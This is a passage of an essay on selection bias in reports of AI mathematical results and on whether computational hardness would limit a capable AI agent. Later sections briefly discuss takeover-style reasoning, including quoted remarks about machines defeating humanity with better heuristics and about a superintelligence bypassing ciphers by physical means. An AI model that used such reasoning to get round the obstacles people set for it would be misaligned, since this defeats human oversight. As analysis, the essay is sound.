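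OpenAI's next announcement illustrates his first complaint. In August the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection" of results, and said each solution had cost less than $2,000 to find. As with industrial solvers, the failures went unpublished. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

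The number of announcements can grow even if the systems aren't improving, because more people are trying to solve problems with them. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of such preprints, treats its list as evidence of what people claim to have solved with AI, not as a count of problems solved.

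### Seven hundred problems at Google DeepMind

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng et al., 2026) provides one of the missing denominators, the number of problems attempted. It reports that Google DeepMind ran its system, Aletheia, on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. Aletheia claimed to have solved 212 of them, according to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of these claims. They found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend. The remaining 13 answered the intended question.

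For eight of those 13 problems, the system had found an already published solution. The other five solutions seemed to be new, though *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* counts only four. The success rate is 30% if we accept the system's claims, 1.9% if we count every problem it helped to settle, and 0.7% if we count only new solutions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating even the 1.9% figure as a rate of successful proof, because it combines proving with searching the literature and nobody had independently checked that all 700 problems were open.

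Feng concludes that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult. Bloom likewise says that many of the AI-solved problems had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. The critic of exam questions did not consider this kind of selection. Erdős posed his problems without an answer key, but mathematicians worked hard on some and ignored others, so a list of open problems contains easy ones that nobody has seriously tried. An AI system that tries the whole list will solve those first.

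Adamczewski and Bloom describe another complete run, in which a system searched for proofs of all 353 statements of Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The system resolved nine statements, or 2.5%, from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. Some statements were variants or parts of a problem, so a system could resolve one and leave the main question open.

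### Sixty-eight conjectures chosen in advance

To exclude the obscure problems, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August 2026. He required that a human solution to any of them be worth publishing in a high-level journal. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, then gave each of five models one attempt at each conjecture. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and the model had to write a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

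Epoch AI also ran Astra with larger budgets and some changes to the software around the model. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts, problem 126 in all four, problem 1 in two of four, and problems 548 and 571 in one of three each. It completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures without solving any.

Problem 1 gives an idea of the standard. It concerns sets of n whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two are an example, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every sum from 0 to 15 exactly once. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The smallest fraction anyone had achieved for large n was about 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be arbitrarily small, so the conjecture is false.

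The number of conjectures solved depends on when the count stops. Astra disproved problem 1 during the fixed-budget run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt cost $405. Their software had recorded Astra's spending at an older model's lower prices. The failed attempts had actually cost about $550 each, so a slightly larger budget would not have made them succeed. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $10,000 per solved conjecture, while all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. Announcing only the five proofs and their individual costs, which ranged from $47 to $1,384, would have made the work look far cheaper.

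Bloom's list is biased towards hard problems, because people and AI systems had already solved many of the easier ones and he chose the ones that looked hardest among the rest. Requiring a Lean proof makes the task harder still. Epoch AI gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, whose disproof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, because the Lean version had to include a deep result missing from the standard library. Astra may therefore have found correct arguments that it could not write out in Lean within the budget. The run measures how often a model produces a checked proof of a famous conjecture at a given cost. The rate for ordinary research questions could be much higher.

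### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time the company said how many problems it had tried, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* puts at roughly 4,000. If each family answers one of these problems, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of them. Counting manuscripts instead of families would raise this to 18%, because alternative proofs and consequences of a result would count as separate successes.

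| Problems tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 700 open Erdős problems, Google DeepMind | 5 apparently new solutions | 0.7% |
| 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems | 9 statements resolved | 2.5% |
| 68 selected conjectures, fixed budget | 2 | 3% |
| 68 selected conjectures, all attempts | 5 | 7% |
| About 4,000 problems, OpenAI | 372 families of results | 9% |

These figures come from different models, problems and standards of proof, so the table doesn't measure progress. Each rate is far lower than someone who read only the announcements might guess. Fortnow estimated hundreds of failed problems for every AI proof, and the rates since August are higher than that implies.

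OpenAI's percentage could be off in either direction. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts are the results that the company judged significant enough to publish, so the model may have solved other problems too. But outsiders don't know how the 4,000 problems were chosen. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of them itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a journalist's question about this. If the model did write the problems, they might be disproportionately ones it can solve, and the percentage would be weak evidence about the problems that mathematicians want to solve.

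Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed on as well. With a list of the failures, mathematicians could check whether the solved problems were the neglected ones, as they were in Google DeepMind's run. On 25 October, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted advised companies to disclose how they select problems.

The checking is also incomplete. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts within 24 hours because of errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also corrected 14 others. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the problems. Infobae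 reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Specialists have yet to review most of the manuscripts, so the three withdrawals can't be used to calculate an error rate.

A Lean proof shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms. As Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes, it doesn't establish that the result is new or important. It also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the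 two do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem.

On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that no algorithm solves every SAT formula with three variables per clause in subexponential time. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are examining the result with Ryan Williams. They have stressed that their involvement does not certify it. If the disproof is correct, selection cannot explain it, because the algorithm has to work on every formula, including those that nobody would choose to pose. It might still have no practical use. A running time of 2^√n, for example, is subexponential, but for 10,000 variables it means 2¹⁰⁰ steps. The result would also leave open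 whether P = NP.

### First Proof

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and nine other mathematicians (2026) reduced the selection effects in another way, by publishing ten questions that had come up in their own research rather than in a prize competition. They had already proved the answers but kept them encrypted until the test was over, so no AI system could find the solutions online.

In the first round, anyone could try the problems for a week. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten, while other companies and amateurs chose what to attempt and report. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. But the organisers set no rules for taking part and did not grade the answers, so this round did little to reduce selective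 reporting.

In the second round of First Proof, the organisers changed the procedure and tested four systems themselves: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams had built around publicly available models (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Adamczewski and Bloom report that thirty experts reviewed the 39 submissions without knowing who had written them, and that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

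That is a far higher rate than in Epoch AI's run, where GPT-5.5 solved none of the 68 conjectures. Some of the difference comes from the rules, since First Proof accepts proofs in ordinary language and the figure of seven combines the results of four systems. The problems also differ, because every First Proof problem has a short proof that a human expert has found. A mathematician who spends a year on a question and gives up cannot submit it. First Proof therefore has much the same posing filter as exams, although its questions are more realistic.

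Both tests count failures, but First Proof is limited to problems that somebody has solved, and Epoch AI's test to problems that nobody had solved. A mathematician's ordinary questions include both kinds. Researchers could sample them fairly by registering each question when it first comes up, before anyone has tried to answer it, and later giving an AI system the whole list, but nobody has yet reported such a test.

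### Gains on fixed sets of problems

Unrepresentative problems can still measure progress. If a later model solves more of the same problems under the same rules, the way the problems were selected can't explain the improvement, because it affected both models equally. This holds even if the critic is right that Humanity's Last Exam is easier than it looks.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level problems with known answers, have risen sharply. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, because a model gets no credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access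 to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's involvement is likely to account for most of such a large improvement.

The gain on Bloom's list covers fewer problems but is harder to dismiss. The problems had no existing solutions that could have leaked into the models' training data, and a computer checked every proof. Astra solved two conjectures under the same conditions in which four other models solved none. It solved both again in every further attempt, so its success was not luck.

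Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes results such as the one on unit distances as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. This claim doesn't depend on a success rate, because a single correct disproof of a famous conjecture shows that AI can do such work, however many failures went unreported.

Bloom's list allows an estimate that doesn't rely on companies to report their failures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October, about two months after Bloom fixed the list in August, people or AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 famous, difficult conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Because the list was already fixed, OpenAI could not improve this result by not mentioning the unsolved problems. OpenAI has not said how many of the remaining 51 its model tried, so they may include both problems it failed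 on and problems it never attempted.

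## What solver successes show about the world a capable agent faces

In debates about advanced AI, some people have treated solver successes like these as evidence about the world in general. They reason that if software already copes with problems that are intractable in theory, computational hardness will do little to hold back a more capable system. Their opponents start from the same theorems about intractability and expect hardness to limit any intelligence, however great.

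### The benign-world inference

The optimists' argument has three premises:

1. Software solves most of the instances of NP-hard problems that people give it.
2. Those instances are typical of the problems that a capable agent would need to solve.
3. A capable agent would do at least as well on such problems as present software does.

It follows that hardness will seldom prevent the agent from solving any given problem. Optimists then conclude that hardness will seldom stop the agent from reaching its goals, which is the benign-world claim. The third premise is hard to dispute, since the agent could run the same software. The selection objection applies to the second premise.

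The essayist Gwern comes close to this argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues against people who think complexity theory rules out powerful AI. In his reconstruction, they argue that most tasks an intelligent agent faces belong to hard complexity classes, and that an agent can solve such tasks only at small sizes. They conclude that the best agent solves only slightly larger instances than other agents, gains only slightly greater rewards, and has only a small effect in the long run. Gwern considers every step questionable or false. He answers the claim about hard classes by saying that SAT and travelling salesman problems are "solved all the time" in practice.

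One of Gwern's examples is a planning problem that becomes a formula with almost 20 million variables. A program solved the formula in 14.5 seconds, not counting the time taken to write it, and never had to undo a guess. But Rintanen, the researcher Gwern quotes on this, says that formulas so large and yet so quick to solve are a peculiarity of the standard planning benchmarks, and that formulas from many other applications are different.

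Gwern's conclusion is more cautious than the claim that the world is benign. He says complexity classes offer little guidance about what AI can do and show at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent. If he is right, they don't show that the world is benign either, so anyone who makes that claim has to rely on the record of solved problems.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argues that hardness theorems don't limit an agent that can exploit some regularity in its own instance of a problem, or avoid the problem altogether. A commenter asked whether combinatorial explosion, rapid growth in the number of possible combinations, might still be a soft limit on intelligence. The reply was that people design engines and processors, although trying designs at random would take impossibly long. Someone who didn't know the answer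 in advance might have guessed that designing a modern processor was intractable. The reply called human success at such problems "at least weak evidence" that other technologies won't require solving an intractable problem.

### The argument from hardness

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory FAIR, draws the opposite conclusion in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026). He complains that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove anything about it. Hardness does have a precise definition, and theorems about it apply to every program, however clever. Adams expects hard problems to occur "often enough in organic settings" to constrain AI systems, as they constrain people. He also proposes that people use hard problems to build obstacles for AI, as cryptographers do for attackers.

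Adams's examples are the travelling salesman problem, SAT, and choosing the most valuable set of items for a bag that can hold only a certain weight. All three are NP-complete, but software solves many large instances of each. The bag problem is easy whenever the weights are small whole numbers. With 100 items and a limit of 1,000 units, a program can solve it by filling in a table of about 100,000 entries, one for each combination of item and weight up to the limit. Adams generalises from the worst case, much as the optimists generalise from solved cases. To show that natural problems constrain an agent, he would need evidence of how often hard instances arise, and he offers none.

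His proposal for deliberate obstacles has a related difficulty. An obstacle built from an easy instance wouldn't stop anyone, so people would need a reliable way to generate hard instances, and NP-hardness alone doesn't provide one.

The technology writer Ramez Naam made an argument from hardness earlier, in a post that Gwern quotes. He cited the travelling salesman problem, chemical simulation and some protein folding as problems whose difficulty grows much faster than their size, and suspected that designing intelligence was another. Suppose the work of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the team's work, which by Naam's reckoning is enough to design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Gwern answered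 that the AI could copy itself without loss, and that its computing power need not be fixed.

A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, considers the case where intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T, it has grown roughly like T log T. Going from T = 100 to T = 1,000 multiplies it by 15, not much more than the tenfold increase from steady growth. The writer, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but says nobody can know for sure.

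Naam's recent case uses measurements of AI research instead of complexity classes. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback from AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he says he could be wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has since examined Anthropic's internal data. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration in the company's progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads METR's report as showing that progress there is already about twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. Outsiders can't fully check this because METR had to redact some of its evidence.

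Noahpinion sums up the dispute as whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The answer depends on the returns to effort in one particular activity, and people have to measure those returns directly. Neither the NP-hardness of route planning nor the success of SAT solvers can settle the question.

### What a filter does to the evidence

How much the solver record tells us about other problems depends on how strongly it has been filtered, and a simple model makes this precise. Suppose that a share p of the problems that agents need to solve are easy and the rest are hard. Solvers always succeed on the easy ones and always fail on the hard ones. A hard problem is r times as likely as an easy one to come to our attention, where r is below 1 if people avoid posing hard problems or don't report their failures. The chance that an observed case is a success is then

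p / (p + (1 − p)r).

If r is 0.05, then out of 1,000 needed problems in a benign world where p is 0.9, we see all 900 easy ones and 5 of the 100 hard ones, so 99.4% of the cases we see are successes. In a harsh world where p is 0.2, we see all 200 easy problems and 40 of the 800 hard ones, so 83.3% are successes. A case we see is therefore only 1.19 times as likely to be a success in the benign world as in the harsh one. If we saw every problem, it would be 4.5 times as likely, since the success rates would be 90% and 20%.

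| What we observe | Support without a filter | Support with r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One success | 4.5 to 1 for the benign world | 1.19 to 1 for the benign world |
| Ten successes | 3.4 million to 1 for the benign world | about 6 to 1 for the benign world |
| One failure | 8 to 1 for the harsh world | 30 to 1 for the harsh world |
| Ten successes and one failure | about 430,000 to 1 for the benign world | about 5 to 1 for the harsh world |

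These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or r, but they show that a filter makes a success much less informative and a failure more informative. In this example, it takes about nineteen successes to offset one failure.

The model also assumes that the cases are independent and that we know r. If both were true, the filter would only make evidence accumulate more slowly, and a hundred successes would still favour the benign world by nearly 50 million to one. But solved cases are seldom independent, and a hundred formulas about the same circuit may be little better evidence about the world than one.

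Not knowing r is a bigger problem. In the model, the odds that a needed problem is easy equal r times the odds of success in the record. Suppose 99% of the observed cases are successes, which is odds of 99 to 1. If r is 1, then 99% of needed problems are easy. If r is 0.05, the share is 83%, and if r is 0.005, it is 33%. Observing more successes, however many, would not show which value of r is correct.

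The model also simplifies by dividing problems into easy and hard, when difficulty depends on the solver and the time limit. It assumes the filter is equally strong in both worlds, but it may be stronger in one, because people who fail often may learn to ask for less.

A failure is evidence this strong only if it was selected in the same way as the successes. Hougardy and Zhong's triangles provide almost no evidence about p, because a determined search for slow instances would probably succeed in either world. The faulty circuits that Beame mentioned are better evidence, because engineers have to deal with them however hard they are.

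Selection is especially strong for engines and processors because an abandoned design leaves no product behind. This puts r close to zero, so the successes are weak evidence about what share of ambitious designs is feasible. The first working processor did show, however, that at least one such design was feasible.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that a similar filter affects measurements of AI itself, because benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which creates "a sort of selection bias" towards clear-cut work. To estimate the effect, he compared the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete 80% of the time. The figures he derived from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is in the direction the selection objection predicts,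 but the ratios don't measure the filter's effect alone. Naam obtained the benchmark figures by converting scores from another index, and companies' internal work differs from benchmark tasks in more than how easy it is to mark.

### Choosing which problems to solve

An optimist can accept all this and reply that the same filter will apply to the agent. If people reach their goals by avoiding hard instances, a capable agent can do the same, and then the success rate on the remaining instances is the one that matters.

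In one of Gwern's examples, a warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way, but its owners can paint lines or stick barcodes on the floor so that it can always locate itself. In another, a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern also quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann, who expected people to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. Predicting an unstable process can take an enormous amount of calculation because tiny differences grow quickly, but someone who can keep correcting the process doesn't need to predict it.

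Sometimes the best choice is to leave a problem alone. In the comments on *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?*, one reader doubted that the price of milk is a true equilibrium, but thought that hiring a consultant to improve it would probably cost more than it was worth. On this view, the market has not solved the hard problem of finding the equilibrium price, but the loss is small.

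The freedom to choose problems is thus a resource, like time or computing power. Suppose that a goal can be reached by any of m routes, and that each route is tractable with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is tractable is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

In the harsh world, where p is 0.2, an agent with ten routes has an 89% chance that at least one will work, about the same as with a single route in the benign world. The agent doesn't need to know beforehand which route is easy, as long as it can try each for a while.

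Conversely, if a plan requires the agent to solve ten separate problems, with no substitute for any of them, then even in the benign world the chance that all ten are easy is only 35%. The claim that most problems are easy therefore doesn't imply that some easy route to the goal exists, or vice versa. Solver records are evidence about how many problems are easy, but the benign-world claim depends on whether an easy route exists.

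In *10 quick takes about AGI*, a LessWrong participant expected some ciphers to defeat even a superintelligence, but questioned whether it would matter that it couldn't find the key to your bitcoin wallet if it could take you and your computer apart atom by atom. Gwern points to more practical evidence in documents leaked from the US National Security Agency. The agency intercepted computers in the post and added hardware to them, tapped the cables between data centres, and obtained keys through legal orders and break-ins. The mathematical strength of a cipher was often among the least important factors in whether a system was secure.

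Alternative routes help less if they share a hard step. The same LessWrong participant conceded that a technology for taking things apart might itself require solving an intractable problem. If ten routes all go through one step that has a 20% chance of being easy, the chance that at least one route is easy is at most 20%.

Another commenter objected that replacing exact solutions with approximations introduces uncertainty, which accumulates. If each of ten steps works 95% of the time, the whole plan works about 60% of the time. An agent can reduce the risk of failure by checking its progress and correcting mistakes. Others in the thread also expected a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. But correcting mistakes takes time, and the agent must survive its first ones.

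### Problems that someone else imposes

An agent can't always choose which problem to solve. An opponent may pick it, a deadline may leave no time to look for another, or only one problem may serve the agent's goal.

Opponents can seek out instances that ordinary users never meet. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks one item from a list, separates the items that belong before it from those that belong after it, and repeats this on each part. A million items in random order take roughly 25 million comparisons. If an attacker arranges the list so that the item picked is always the smallest one left, the same program needs about 500 billion, which Gwern notes is enough to overload a service. Programmers can defend against this by picking items at random, so the attacker can't tell which arrangement will be bad. This works because sorting is easy and only the method has a weakness. Random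 choices don't help an attacker break a well-designed cipher, which resists every known method.

Deadlines matter less when an approximate answer will do. Gwern quotes Lipton and Regan on weather forecasting, where a forecast for tomorrow is useless if it takes a week to compute, so it makes sense to accept a rougher one that is ready in time. But some tasks have no useful rough answer, and for those, extra computing power may help little. If solving time doubles with every added variable, a machine a million times faster can handle only 20 more variables by the same deadline.

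Gwern replies that even doubling the feasible problem size would be more than a slight advantage. A faster machine could do that for some exponential problems. On Hougardy and Zhong's triangles, the fitted solving time doubles with about every ten cities, so an agent that could handle 200 cities could handle about 400 with a machine a million times faster. If the time instead doubled with each added variable, the same speedup would take an agent from 1,000 variables to about 1,020.

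A fixed goal also rules out some of the workarounds that made hardness look harmless. Taking apart a bitcoin owner's computer works if the goal is to stop the owner from using the bitcoin, but it doesn't help an agent that wants to spend the coins unless the key is stored in the machine.

Researchers who choose their own questions can switch to an easier one and publish the result, but the AI agents tested in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* had to answer questions chosen for them. The experimenters gave the agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days to answer. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and when their own reviews found weaknesses, they added caveats and carried on with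 unpromising ideas.

Both runs ended with more than half the budget for model use unspent and hours still left, so computational hardness did not stop them. The experimenters blame a lack of judgement. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, the result counts against a forecast by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes. Patel notes that AI has overtaken the best humans within a few years wherever people can check its answers and let it practise thousands of times. He expects the same in AI research because he thinks it shares those features. Parts of it do, such as making a program run faster, but much of the work in these two studies was deciding which ideas deserved more effort.

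### Having better heuristics than one's rivals

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, says that robots trying to defeat humanity would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. They would only need better heuristics, or rules of thumb, than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. Hard problems hinder humans too, so an agent can win by handling them slightly better than we do. If Aaronson is right, the share of real-world problems that are easy hardly matters to a contest between humans and machines.

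Board games show that a program can beat its opponents without solving the game. Nathan Myhrvold, a former Microsoft executive, argued that some mathematical problems will always be challenging for computers, so people who work on them need not fear for their jobs. Gwern points out that chess and Go are hard in the same sense and that machines already beat everyone at both. Deciding who wins from a given position in a generalised version of Go may be even harder than NP-complete problems, but a program only has to choose better moves than its opponent. Small advantages also add up. In 2016, the ratings of the best chess program and of Magnus Carlsen at his peak implied that the program would score about 94% in single games. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

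Chess therefore supports both sides. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, as the CITP post says, and yet the stronger player nearly always wins.

In chess, both players face much the same problem, but with a cipher, the key's owner has a much easier problem than an attacker does. Adding one bit to the key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key and adds almost nothing to the owner's. Twenty more bits cancel out a million-fold advantage in computing power. A much weaker party can therefore hold off a stronger one, provided it gets to set the problem and leaves no other way in.

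The advantage is also limited where existing heuristics are already good. By 2007, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, so even a perfect solver could not shorten it by more than that. Gwern is right that a shipping company would gain a lot by removing the last 1 or 2% of waste from its routes, but only if that much waste remains.

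Finally, some goals don't require beating a rival. A drug has to work against the disease, and a bridge has to carry its load. If the only effective drug is one that no feasible search would find, even the best searcher will fail.

### Working at the edge of what is solvable

Optimists can also question which way the selection effect runs. A commenter on *Is computational hardness the rule or the exception?* said that researchers work at the current frontier of hardness. If researchers skip the easy problems, the cases we observe may be harder than typical ones.

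In the model above, this means r can be greater than 1. At least one solver finished 66% of the instances submitted to MIPLIB 2017, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. If hard instances were five times as likely as easy ones to reach the library, 91% of the instances in everyday use would be easy. The factor of five is again only an illustration, but it is not absurd, given how many submissions came from people who were having trouble or looking for a challenge.

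However, researchers at the frontier also skip the hopeless problems, and the argument counts only the easy ones they skip. In one possible world, 70% of needed problems are trivial, 20% are at the frontier and 10% are hopeless. In another, the trivial and hopeless shares are swapped. If researchers work only at the frontier and solve half of what they attempt, their success rate is 50% in both worlds. Selection at the frontier therefore supports neither side, because the success rate depends on where researchers choose to work.

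Solving instances that had been open for years is more informative, because it shows that some problems that looked hopeless are not. But an opponent can choose problems far harder than those. A cipher designer aims well beyond what solvers can currently do and leaves a margin for future progress, so steady gains on researchers' problems may bring an attacker no closer to breaking the cipher.

Sanjeev Arora suggested a kind of evidence that depends less on which problems people happen to study. In the same discussion, he argued that the hardness cryptographers exploit requires something discrete in a problem's definition, such as whole bits, whereas "real life is real-valued". In one of his examples, the task is to recover a secret string of bits from clues about whether certain selections of the bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of the clues are wrong, and the task is believed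 to be hard. If the secret instead consists of ordinary numbers and each clue is a slightly inaccurate weighted sum of them, the task becomes linear regression, which a spreadsheet can do.

Arora also thought that a problem is less likely to be hard in practice when its hardness is difficult to prove. Any first-year student can prove that quadratic programming, a form of optimisation with squared terms, is NP-hard, and he expected it to be hard in real life too. Proving that a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute took prizewinning work, and the result may not survive small changes to the problem. Barak liked the idea that people are unlikely to meet this kind of hardness in practice, and thought it might extend to some discrete problems.

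This argument starts from the structure of problems, so unreported failures don't undermine it directly. But it is only a rule of thumb, and Arora granted that some real-valued problems are difficult, especially those with a discrete element. Part of his evidence is also subject to the usual selection effect, since he had heard that equilibrium problems are very easy on real-life instances. And many decisions are discrete even when the quantities involved are continuous, such as whether to load a parcel of a given weight onto a van.
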